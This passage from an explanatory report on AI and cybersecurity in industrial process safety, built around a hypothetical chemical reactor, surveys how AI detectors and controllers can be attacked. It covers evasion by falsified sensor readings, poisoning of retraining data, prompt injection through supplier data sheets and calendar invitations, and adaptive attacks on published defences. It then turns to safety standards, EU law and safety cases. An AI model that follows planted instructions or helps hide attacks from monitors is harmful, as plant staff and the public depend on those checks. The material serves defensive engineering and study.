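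Attackers often spend months inside a network before a fast final step. Those in Ukraine had been there for at least six months, and those at Petro Rabigh came back two months after their first failure. For most of that time, a person following up a passive alert could have stopped them. Automatic response helps most at the end, when the attacker starts sending commands, but a wrong response also does the most harm then.

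CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Where AI does change control logic, they want safety thresholds, independent sensor readings or changes of state that bring a person in. They also ask for the following:

- a fallback to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails
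- a set level of performance below which the plant stops using the AI
- logs that distinguish the AI's decisions from those of people and other machines
- the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass it, in the plant's safety and incident procedures

Requiring human approval loses much of the speed that automation is meant to provide. But the reactor's trip already acts without approval, and engineers accept this because it follows one fixed rule that they can test and because they have analysed what happens when it acts wrongly. An automatic security response can meet the same standard if it is equally narrow. The table applies this standard to four responses at the reactor.

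| Automatic response | If the alarm is false | If a real emergency set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse program changes to the trip | An engineer waits, on the rare occasions when one is making a change | No effect on the trip |
| Close the link to the office network | Reports and forecasts stop for a while | Little effect, if the plant can run alone |
| Disconnect the cooling-water controller | The operator loses sight and control of the cooling | The operator loses them when they matter most |
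| Trip the reactor | Lost production and a risky restart | The reactor stops, probably as it should |

The first two are good candidates for full automation, even with hundreds of false alarms a year. The third should wait for a person, who can first make sure that somebody is at the cooling valve. Tripping the reactor on an anomaly score alone would require a false-alarm rate thousands of times lower than 0.1%. A plant could get closer to that rate by also requiring independent evidence, such as an unauthorised program change confirmed by comparison with a trusted copy.

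## AI models that an attacker can manipulate

Software that automatically refuses changes to the reactor's trip program works only if an alarm triggers it. If a machine-learning model raises the alarm, an attacker may be able to suppress the alarm by altering the model's input data. Models that advise operators, move valves or take part in a safety function have the same weakness.

### Three kinds of manipulation

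A manipulated model is one whose inputs, training data or instructions an attacker has altered to change its output.

An attacker can mislead a trained model by altering its inputs. A detector that judges a reactor's cooling from temperature, water flow and valve position might switch from "fault" to "normal" after changes so small that an operator would take them for noise. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. According to TR 5469, inputs that fool one model often fool others with a different design. Researchers have also changed the output of image models by putting stickers on objects, so an attacker may not need access to the system's data connections.

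Voting protects models less well than it protects thermometers, because an input altered to fool one model can also fool others. Suppose the plant runs three different models and follows any two that agree, and an input that fools one has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of the others. An attacker who has prepared an input against one model then fools at least one of the other two, and so wins the vote, 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time.

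An attacker can change what a model learns by poisoning its training data. If an attacker makes low cooling flow look ordinary for a few weeks and the plant then retrains its detector on data from those weeks, the new detector will accept low flow as normal, even after the attacker has left.

Prompt injection works on language models, which receive both instructions and data as text. An attacker puts instructions into a document, email or web page, and the model follows them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, and that this matters more for agents because they routinely read outside material. At the reactor, hidden text in a supplier's data sheet could lead a maintenance assistant to record a relief valve as tested. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which examines language models that turn industrial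 documents into new ones, lists falsified information and suppressed instructions among the main threats. It found no earlier research on targeted attacks through such documents.

### Telling an attack from drift or error

Every model makes some mistakes even without an attack. Models also become less accurate as conditions change, a problem called drift. TR 5469 distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example when a hot summer warms the reactor's cooling water. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes, for example when a new recipe makes 125 °C as dangerous as 135 °C used to be.

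An attacker can time a model's failure to do the most harm, whereas mistakes and drift happen without such timing. If a detector misses one cooling fault in 200, a random fault has a 0.5% chance of getting past it. An attacker who can find one of the missed cases and reproduce it gets past the detector every time, and a test on random faults does not measure that risk.

Drift and poisoning also call for opposite remedies. Staff correct drift by retraining on recent data, but after poisoning they should restore an older, trusted copy because the recent data are corrupted. If they mistake poisoning for drift, retraining may strengthen the attack's effect on the model. CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new plant data and also watching for manipulation. Both are reasonable, but continuous refinement gives an attacker regular chances to interfere. A plant can reduce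 the risk by keeping dated copies of its training data. If a retrained model misses more faults than the old one in the usual comparison, staff should rule out poisoning before installing it.

### Four roles at the reactor

The harm a manipulated model can do depends mostly on its role.

| Role | Example | What a manipulated output could do | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to operators | Recommends set points and explains alarms | Persuade the operator to raise the set point or dismiss a real alarm | Operator's judgement, 135 °C alarm, trip, relief valve |
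| Controller within fixed limits | Chooses a set point from 110 to 130 °C | Hold the reactor at the worst permitted setting | The limits, alarm, operator, trip, relief valve |
| Detector | Looks for signs of tampering with the cooling | Miss an attack, or raise false alarms until staff ignore it | Alarm, operator, trip, relief valve |
| Part of a safety function | Estimates the hottest point in the vessel for the trip | Stop the trip from acting, or trip the reactor needlessly | Relief valve, and the operator if the alarm has its own thermometer |

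The adviser seems harmless because a person makes the decision. But at one alarm a year, operators normally bring the temperature down nine times in ten. If a manipulated adviser persuades them to do the wrong thing at half the alarms, the trip faces

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 demands a year.

With a PFD of 0.005, the reactor then runs away at a rate of about once in 360 years while the manipulation lasts, almost three times the owner's limit of once in 1,000 years.

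The last role is the most dangerous because a manipulated estimate can raise the trip's PFD to 1. It is safer to keep the fixed rule at 150 °C and let the model trip the reactor earlier but never prevent a trip. An attacker could then use the model only to cause spurious trips.

### Experiments on detectors

Much of the research uses recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore, or from WADI, its companion site for water distribution. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker controls some of SWaT's sensors and wants to hide a physical attack from a neural-network detector. The attacker needed to control an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors that the detector monitored, or 3.74 of 26 signals when the detector also read on/off devices.

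Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) got a similar result in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. By altering 4 of WADI's 82 readings, they cut the share of attack time that the detector flagged from 68% to 12%. One version of their attack required no knowledge of how the detector works internally. Replayed old readings stop agreeing with the other signals, so they raised more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the signals. But all of Blakely's detectors missed replayed data, so a plant should not count on replays raising alarms.

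*Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes an attack that sends one false value to the controller and a different one to the detector. A plant can look for this attack by comparing what the two devices received.

Simple rules may not catch attacks that a detector misses. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes changes to the data designed to evade both the neural detectors at SWaT and WADI and the sites' fixed rules about which readings can occur together. The changes reduced the detectors' accuracy by more than 50% on average while satisfying the rules.

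Poisoning a detector's training data appears to be harder. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) assumes that the plant regularly retrains its detector and that the attacker can falsify some sensors between retrainings. The retrained detector then missed attacks it would otherwise have caught. In a later study with Demetrio, the same researchers used a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant instead of recordings, and found it difficult to poison a process whose controllers react to every false reading. Recordings can't react, so experiments on them probably make attacks look easier than they are.

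Training a detector on altered examples helps to some extent. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021) found that altered inputs lowered the performance of two classifiers on electricity grid data by 16 and 20 percentage points. Training on such inputs improved it again. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies the same remedy to SWaT. This training works best against the kinds of alteration that the trainers anticipated. According to TR 5469, two well-known methods for cleaning altered inputs failed in some scenarios.

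Nearly all these experiments assume an attacker who can already falsify sensor readings. That attacker could endanger the reactor even if it had no AI, because an ordinary controller also acts on false temperature readings. Manipulating the detector lets the attacker stay hidden for longer. The experiments therefore give a plant little reason to remove a detector, but good reason to keep its other safeguards even when it has one.

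### Experiments on controllers and language models

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to earn rewards for doing its task while staying within safety limits. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, altered what trained controllers observed in simulated robot tasks. One effective attack pushed the controller towards a higher reward, so it broke its safety limits while appearing to perform well. The equivalent at the reactor would be a controller that raises output by running too hot, which a production manager might mistake for an improvement.

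*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes that the attacker can't see inside the controller, and tests three defences. Training the controller to respond similarly to slightly different observations reduced the harm caused by attacks, while the other two defences gave inconsistent protection. The tests used robots, whose tasks last seconds or minutes. A reactor changes more slowly, which gives operators more time to notice an attack but also gives the attacker more time.

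*Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases run on 30 language-model agents. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the attacker's planted instructions about a quarter of the time, and more often when the attacker reinforced them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models resist such attacks better. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that they succeeded about 1% of the time against its Claude Opus 4.5 model working in a web browser, and still called this a meaningful risk. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who planted text in 100 documents would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

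Defences have often performed better in their designers' tests than under determined attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* similarly concludes that existing defences reduce the risk but do not solve the problem.

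Injected text can also make an AI assistant operate physical equipment. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair sent users of Google's Gemini assistant calendar invitations containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked about the day's appointments, the assistant could open window shutters or switch on a boiler. The attackers needed only the victim's email address, and Google has since added defences. The assistant controlled the home's boiler directly, which the agencies' guidance would discourage in a plant.

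A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safe behaviour in text does not transfer to the commands an agent sends through software tools. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) considers the commands that operators type to industrial controllers. Whether such a command is safe depends on the state of the plant. "Reduce cooling to 20%" is harmless when the reactor is cold and dangerous at 140 °C. A model that receives only the words can't tell the difference, however capable it is. It also needs the temperature, but an attacker can then mislead it by tampering with the thermometer as well as the text.

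### What agencies and standards bodies would allow

CISA and its partners take a stricter position and say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information. They also want systems to have a fallback to conventional or manual control, people to remain responsible for safety, and operators to be trained to check a model's output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

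The standards bodies sort AI software by how well engineers can demonstrate that it is safe. TR 5469 defines three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the software under existing safety standards. A simple formula with a few parameters that an engineer can check would qualify.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
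- **Class III:** no known set of methods does so.

It combines the classes with usage levels, which describe how close the software is to a safety function.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions | Estimates the temperature on which the trip acts |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make decisions | Checks the trip's thermometers for wear |
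| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | Helps to write or test the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | Changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety system and unable to affect it | Writes production reports on the office network |

Class I software can follow existing standards at every level, and class II software must meet additional requirements at every level except D. Class III software and models that continue to learn during operation are acceptable only at level D. This rules out detectors and controllers that learn during operation, which would be the easiest to poison.

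The two positions are closer than they seem. A large language model would probably fall into class III, since nobody can yet show that its behaviour meets the standard for a safety function. If it were used to advise on set points, it would be at level C, because bad advice changes how often the trip must act. TR 5469 therefore offers no accepted way to use it there, even with an operator making the final decision. The positions differ mainly on narrower models, such as a small, fixed neural network. The standards might allow one inside a trip, while the agencies warn only that AI may not meet the necessary safety standards.

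The next edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these classes. The IEC's 2025 draft of part 1 covers class I software, and class II software if developers also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification. The standard's safety integrity levels can apply to hardware that runs any of the three classes. The draft scope for part 3, on software, also mentions class III, but the wording leaves the conditions unclear. In the final draft of part 3, which went to the vote together with part 1, the IEC moved its guidance on data-driven systems into a separate annex.

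TS 22440 has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project to adopt part 1, says that part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 appears first, engineers will be allowed to use class II software before they have the full conditions for using it.

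Neither TR 5469 nor TS 22440 fully addresses attacks on AI models. TR 5469 does not cover how to control malevolent action, but it warns that properties that resist attack can contradict those that functional safety needs. For example, one defence it lists makes small random changes to a model's inputs so that an attacker can't predict the result, whereas safety engineers want a system that gives the same answer every time they repeat a test. According to BSI, the UK standards body, TS 22440 will include general considerations on how security threats affect the safety of AI.

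In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone defending the use of AI in safety today would be asked why they took the risk. One day, someone may instead have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented an accident. For the reactor, that day is some way off because a fixed rule at 150 °C is already enough. It may come sooner for hazards that cannot be detected from a single reading, such as a person walking towards a moving robot.

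### What EU law requires

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether a model that is trained once and then frozen counts as self-evolving. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, and people must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times. At the reactor, the regulation would cover the stirrer and the pumps, while other EU law covers the pressure vessel.

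The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in certain products, such as pressure equipment, if the law on those products requires an outside assessment. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data and altered inputs. People overseeing the system must be able to stop it in a safe state and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

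The Act does not treat a component intended solely for cybersecurity as a safety component in critical infrastructure. This makes sense for a tool that scans office email, but a security model that can disconnect a waterworks' pumps may also be exempt from the requirements for safety components, even though its mistakes could harm people.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems in infrastructure and 2 August 2027 for those in products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

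### Harm that stays within the limits

Engineers commonly put a simple, independent limiter around a model they can't fully verify. TR 5469 calls this a supervision function, or safety cage. At the reactor, the model could propose any set point, but a short fixed program would reject anything below 110 °C or above 130 °C. Engineers can test that program completely, and it works the same whether the model is mistaken or manipulated.

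Like the trip, the limiter needs its own thermometer, or a false reading that deceives the model will deceive the limiter too.

A limiter that checks only the set point can miss a hazard that builds up slowly, even if it has its own thermometer. Suppose workers feed 100 kg of a chemical into the reactor each hour, and at 110 °C only 80 kg of it reacts. If a model holds the reactor at 110 °C for seven and a half hours, 150 kg of unreacted chemical builds up, while every command stays within the limits and the temperature looks safe. If that 150 kg can heat the mixture by 40 °C when it reacts, it can take the reactor to its trip temperature of 150 °C.

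Wear is even slower. If the vessel can withstand 10,000 swings between 110 °C and 130 °C, it would last 27 years at one swing a day, but only 14 months if a model caused one every hour.

Each case has a simple remedy. The limiter could track the unreacted chemical and stop the feed once 100 kg has built up, which would take five hours. It could also count temperature swings and allow no more than two a day. But engineers have to think of each kind of harm in advance, and each new rule needs more measurements that an attacker might falsify. The fixed rules that Jia and colleagues evaded were also simple checks.

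Tighter limits reduce the harm an attacker can cause through the model, but also the model's benefit. TR 5469 points out that overly simple limits can leave a model doing little more than imitating the limiter. If the reactor is safe only between 118 °C and 122 °C, a model that chooses the set point can contribute almost nothing, and an ordinary controller would be a better choice.

A more flexible approach is to calculate whether the plant could still return to safety from its present state. Suppose the backup controller needs four minutes to take effect and the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute. The plant must hand over control by 142 °C, or the reactor will reach 150 °C and trip before the backup takes effect. If the temperature is rising by 1 °C a minute, the plant can wait until 146 °C. The calculation needs a reliable estimate of how fast the reactor can heat up, which is harder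 to verify than a fixed handover temperature.

A limiter is therefore much better protection against sudden harm than against gradual harm, and the trip should not depend on it.

### Switching off a suspect model

When security staff suspect that someone has manipulated a model, the obvious step is to switch it off. This is safe if the plant can run without the model, but staff may have stopped maintaining the old controller or be out of practice at controlling the reactor by hand. CISA and its partners list this as a risk of depending on AI.

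Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker has manipulated the controller, and that staff need a week to find out. If the controller has been manipulated, it will overheat the reactor during that week. A well-maintained fallback has a 1% chance of letting the reactor overheat in the same week, and a neglected one has a 30% chance. The table gives the chance of a runaway, excluding ordinary accidents. In the last column, an attacker who manipulated the controller has also disabled the trip.

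| Choice | Trip is sound | Attacker also disabled the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Switch to a well-maintained fallback | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| Switch to a neglected fallback | 0.0015 | 0.03 |

If the trip is sound, switching to a neglected fallback is three times as dangerous as leaving the suspect model in control. If the trip is in doubt, even a neglected fallback is safer than the model, though stopping the reactor is better than either. Security staff should therefore check the trip before deciding whether to leave the model in control.

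The percentages are invented, and the comparison between them matters more than their values. When the trip works, switching off the model is safer only if the fallback is less likely to overheat the reactor than the model is to be manipulated. An attacker who knows that the fallback is weak could also plant false signs of manipulation so that security staff switch the model off.

Regular practice keeps a fallback usable, but it has its own risk. If each changeover has a 1% chance of overheating the reactor, monthly practice adds 0.12 demands a year to the usual 0.1. The reactor would then run away about once in 900 years, just outside the owner's limit. With practice every three months, it would run away about once in 1,400 years. Staff can practise more often on a simulator, or while the vessel contains only water.

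Switching off also has to lead somewhere. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorisation triggers the correct response. A robot arm that is holding a heavy part should lower it before stopping. The right exit for the reactor's controller likewise depends on the stage of the process:

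- With the feed running, the old controller takes over at a set point of 120 °C and the operator watches the cooling.
- With the feed stopped but the mixture still reacting, the cooling valve opens fully and stays open.
- With the vessel cold and empty, staff can simply switch the model off.

These exits must work without the model, so the program for them should run in the ordinary controller. Plants also need to know what else uses the model's output. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. If the 135 °C alarm uses the model's temperature estimate, switching off the model also disables the alarm.

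The agencies also want vendors to disclose any sign that a model can give improper advice. A plant that receives such a notice has the same options as in the table, but must choose without having seen anything wrong itself.

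## Safety cases that take attackers into account

When a plant's operators learn of a problem with one of its models, they have to work out which of their reasons for thinking the reactor safe depend on that model. A safety case sets out those reasons as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988, and the nuclear, rail and military sectors use them too. Engineers usually write safety cases with accidents in mind, and an attacker can invalidate such a case even when every test result in it is correct.

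### A safety case for the reactor

The reactor's case starts from the claim that a runaway will happen at most once in 1,000 years. Three smaller claims support it:

- The reactor overheats no more than once in 10 years. The evidence is the plant's operating records and a study of what can cause overheating.
- The trip fails on no more than one overheating in 100. The evidence is failure data for the valves and thermometers, the results of the annual tests, and a timing test in which the feed valve closed within 12 seconds.
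- Whatever makes the reactor overheat leaves the trip working. The evidence is drawings and inspections of the trip's separate thermometers, logic and power supply.

The third claim is easy to forget, but engineers cannot multiply the first two figures without it. The argument also holds only if the plant keeps to the same recipe, staff carry out the annual test, and nobody has altered the trip's program.

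Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines a widely used notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s.

| Element | Drawn as | Example from the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The trip fails on at most one overheating in 100 |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about how often the reactor overheats and whether the trip then works |
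| Solution | Circle | Results of the annual tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The present recipe, with a set point of 120 °C |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Nobody has altered the trip's program |
| Justification | Oval marked J | IEC 61508 gives the method for calculating the PFD |

In Goal Structuring Notation, arrows with solid heads connect a goal to the claims and evidence that support it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context and assumptions. The arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself. A small diamond under a goal means that nobody has argued for it yet. The 2021 version also allows challenges to a claim to be drawn next to it.

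The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) points out that drawing an argument this way does not make it true. In September 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, and had missed the danger that caused the crash.

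The standard defines an assumption as a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsubstantiated. For the reactor, it matters how wrong the one about the trip's program can be. If *p* is the chance that someone has disabled the trip, the case needs

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.005 ≤ 0.01,

which means that *p* can be at most about 0.5%.

Nobody can measure *p*, so one objection to including attackers in a safety case is that it puts a guess among measured quantities. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, suggest using probability to indicate how much confidence a system needs. The reactor's engineers have to be 99.5% sure that nobody has disabled the trip. This figure is a target, whereas the attack probability in Cyber LOPA is an input. Engineers must still judge whether audits of the key switch and comparisons with a trusted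 copy of the program are enough to meet the target. In 2025 the club's Security Informed Safety Working Group was still writing guidance on how to evaluate such risks.

### Why the assumption has to become a claim

Safety engineers could keep the assumption and rely on their security colleagues to make it true. *An Example for Safety and Security* uses a hypothetical power plant to show what may follow. The plant keeps its four turbines in separate buildings so that if one flies apart, it cannot damage the others. But a single control system runs all four, and its commands pass through network switches of the same make and version. An attacker who finds a flaw in the switches can replace the commands and wreck all four turbines at once.

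Safety engineers who assume a secure network have no reason to object to unencrypted commands, or to switches whose software nobody checks after installation. If they start from the hazard of false commands, they ask for encryption, regular checks of the switches, and a small backup network to run the turbines while staff restore the main one. Only a safety analysis can determine how long the backup must last and what it must be able to do.

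The safety case needs an argument, with evidence, that attackers have not defeated the safety trip. Engineers could put that argument in a combined safety and security case, in a branch of the safety case, or in a separate security case.

### A single case

A combined case has one top claim, that the plant is safe and secure, and one team responsible for it. No issue can be missed because it was left out of two separate documents, and a conflict should be easy to see because both requirements are under the same goal. This may well be the sensible choice for a small plant where the same two engineers look after the trip and the firewall.

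A combined safety and security case is harder to produce for larger plants. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, argues that the two fields have different goals, styles of argument and appetites for risk, which makes it difficult to construct a single argument. The timetables also differ. Safety analysis may start months before the security programme, so a combined case would delay the safety work. Once the plant is running, a combined case would instead delay the security work, because new security flaws appear much faster than new hazards.

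A lack of skilled staff is another problem, and Johnson and Kelly cite industry surveys in which it is one of the biggest difficulties in security. They also warn that people tend to be overconfident when judging matters outside their own field, so a safety engineer may sign off a security claim without knowing what is missing. In 2019 they reported that no combined method had been widely adopted.

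### Security inside the safety case

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, keep the safety case and ask, for each claim, what an attacker would change. Their example is an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The table applies some of their findings to the controller that trips the reactor.

| Claim | What an attacker changes | Consequence for the trip's controller |
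|---|---|---|
| The device works safely | The case must state who might attack and with what resources | Engineers decide whether to cover a contractor with a laptop |
| It will go on working safely | Attackers improve, so protection weakens with age | The controller may need replacing before it wears out |
| Staff have configured it correctly | Someone may change the settings on purpose | A second person checks changes, and fewer people have access |
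| The supplier delivers the same device that the assessors tested | Someone may alter it on the way | Staff compare its software with a trusted copy |
| The developers have dealt with its weaknesses | Development tools may insert code or hide findings | The test software needs checking as well |

They also add claims that an analysis of accidents alone would leave out. The device must not leak information that makes an attack easier, and nobody should be able to use it to attack other equipment. In their example, much of the finished case is about security, and they expect some cases to lead to substantial design changes.

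Putting safety and security claims in the same case helps reviewers find conflicts between them. The reactor's operator has 28 seconds to notice a failed trip and stop the feed by hand. If one case contains both a claim that the operator can do this and a claim that the panel locks when idle, a reviewer can see that the lock could stop the operator from acting in time. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that new security functions need careful design so that they do not conflict with reliability and availability, and that some compromises may be necessary. They also expect it to be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the test that UK law applies to safety.

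The weakness of the approach is that it starts from safety. Johnson and her co-authors object that methods that extend safety techniques discard much of what security staff know. The theft of the reactor's recipe harms nobody, so it might be left out of a safety case, though the thief may have learned which temperatures to aim for. The added claim about leaks covers this example, but only because Bloomfield and colleagues thought of it. In a later paper also called *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues apply the approach to a smart device, an instrument that contains its own software.

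### Two cases that exchange findings

Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) keeps the safety and security teams and their cases separate but sets points where they must exchange findings. Without such points, each team tends to assume the other's work is sound. BSI's *Technical Guide* (2025) lists two common mistakes of this sort: treating a safety approval as though it covered security, and assuming that the other field has done its job perfectly.

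The technical half of the framework has five steps, which Johnson's thesis describes in detail:

1. The two teams agree on goals, a dictionary of terms and the points at which they will exchange findings. They can keep separate definitions of "risk" if both understand how these relate. At the reactor, security staff might undertake to report any new flaw in the trip's controller within a day.
2. Each team plans its own work and records what it needs from the other, including any gaps it cannot yet fill.
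3. Each team writes its own case and links the claims to the evidence.
4. The teams link the two cases. At the reactor, one link might run from the attack "someone loads a new program from the workstation" to the failure "the trip does not respond".
5. When something changes, staff update the evidence and follow the links to the claims it affects.

The second and third steps are ordinary good practice in each field. The framework's contribution lies in the other three.

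Johnson demonstrates how to link a safety case to a security analysis, using an insulin pump as the example. One claim in the pump's safety case is that its designers have dealt adequately with commands that deliver too much insulin. The analysis behind that claim lists malicious commands as a possible cause, and Johnson links this entry to a security analysis of how someone might send them. In October 2016 researchers disclosed flaws in a real pump, including unencrypted messages and weak pairing with its remote control. When Johnson adds these flaws to the security analysis, the links lead to the claim about excess insulin. A safety engineer who doesn't understand the radio protocol can then see that the claim no longer holds. The links do not show how to respond, for example by recalling the pump or accepting the risk.

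The same method can cover the response to an attack. Johnson sets out seven exchange points for dealing with new information about threats. At one of them, security staff identify the equipment and data they need as evidence and collect them if this does not conflict with safety. Such an exchange might have saved the evidence at Petro Rabigh, where, according to Schneider, removing the processors cleared their memory.

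Separate safety and security cases still require people who understand both fields, because somebody has to draw the links between them. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, expect companies to create a new role for this, similar to an engineer who makes sure a system's parts work together. The other half of the framework requires the teams to argue that they deserve confidence, for instance that the analysts are competent and that somebody has the authority to settle disputes. This can reveal a shortage of skills but doesn't fix it. A three-person security team may not have time for the meetings, and each extra exchange point takes time from patching and monitoring.

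The framework has found some use outside universities. *Security Informed Safety* (SCSC, 2025), a guide for practitioners, uses it to build a joint safety and security case.

### A worked example with numbers

Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly tried the framework's linking step on two standards. They took 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 security requirements from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They sorted these into seven types and linked safety and security requirements of the same type. For example, they linked six safety requirements on resources and timing, such as a guaranteed maximum time for a task, to four security requirements, such as giving important tasks priority.

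They then defined four states that the system could be in.

| State | Types of safety requirement broken |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Resource use and timing |
| 2 | Failure behaviour, failure detection and recovery |
| 3 | Communication and trust |

The links went into a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of connected events in which evidence about one event changes the probabilities of the others. Security staff enter which classes of security requirement have been broken, and the network calculates the probability of states 1, 2 and 3. The safety engineer can then start on the right kind of repair.

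A small invented example shows the principle. Suppose that timing requirements are broken 2% of the time in normal conditions and 30% of the time when an intruder has interfered with task priorities. If staff are certain of the interference, the probability of state 1 is 30%. If they think there is a 10% chance of it, the probability is

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048, or about 5%.

At the reactor, 5% might justify timing the trip's response that day.

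The network's output is only as reliable as its links, which rest on expert judgement. For example, the 2020 paper puts the requirement on dynamic reconfiguration, a system's ability to rearrange itself after a fault, in the group on resources and timing, while Johnson's thesis from the same year puts it under diversity. The table in the thesis also leaves three of the 21 security requirements without a group, including physical protection, so a broken cabinet lock might not change the network's output.

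Johnson and colleagues also point out that the network has no sense of time and that the four states cannot represent several kinds of failure at once. They suggest that state 2 is probably of more concern than state 3, but this may not hold at the reactor, because a forged thermometer reading is a failure of communication and trust, and it could stop the trip from acting.

The example also uses the states in place of a safety case, because modelling the arguments implicit in both standards would have taken months. It therefore shows how a security breach can lead to a broken safety requirement, but does not trace the effect to a claim about accidents. Johnson carried out this study, independent researchers did two others on the framework's links, and the thesis describes the evaluation as partial.

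### Keeping a case up to date

A safety case goes out of date the way a trip develops a hidden fault. Suppose a flaw that defeats one of the claims appears once every two years on average, and staff review the case once a year. By the formula λT/2, the case is wrong about a quarter of the time. Monthly reviews would cut that to about 2%, but a full review takes far longer than a test of the trip.

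Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, describe modular safety cases, in which engineers argue for the safety of each component separately. After a patch to the trip's controller, engineers need to review only that module again. This works only if the components cannot interfere with one another, and an intruder who moves from the workstation to the trip violates that condition.

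Software can also help find the affected claims. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025, revised January 2026) puts the 2021 notation standard into a form that programs can process. A program could then list every goal that relies on a certain test result, though it could not judge whether those goals still hold.

Safety cases are one type of assurance case. ISO (2025) has issued guidance on writing, maintaining and updating assurance cases for both the safety and the security of health software.

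### Arguing about a manipulated model

None of this deals with a machine-learning model that an attacker can deceive or retrain. Researchers have proposed several ways to do so, mostly for medical devices, vehicles and language models. These proposals can be tried on the reactor model that chooses a set point between 110 and 130 °C.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Johnson (2021) treats attacks on an infusion pump controlled by machine learning as causes of two hazards already in the pump's safety analysis: delivering the wrong treatment and forcing a sudden handover to a nurse or doctor. The attacks include poisoned training data, false inputs designed to deceive the model, and repeated queries that reveal how it behaves. At the reactor, the corresponding hazards might be a build-up of unreacted chemicals and an unexpected return to manual control during an alarm.

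A safety function that acts when it should not can also be a hazard. Guidance from the University of York on a self-driving test vehicle notes that an attacker could trigger its emergency brake in the middle of a road junction. A safety case that lists only the ways a model can fail to act would miss this hazard.

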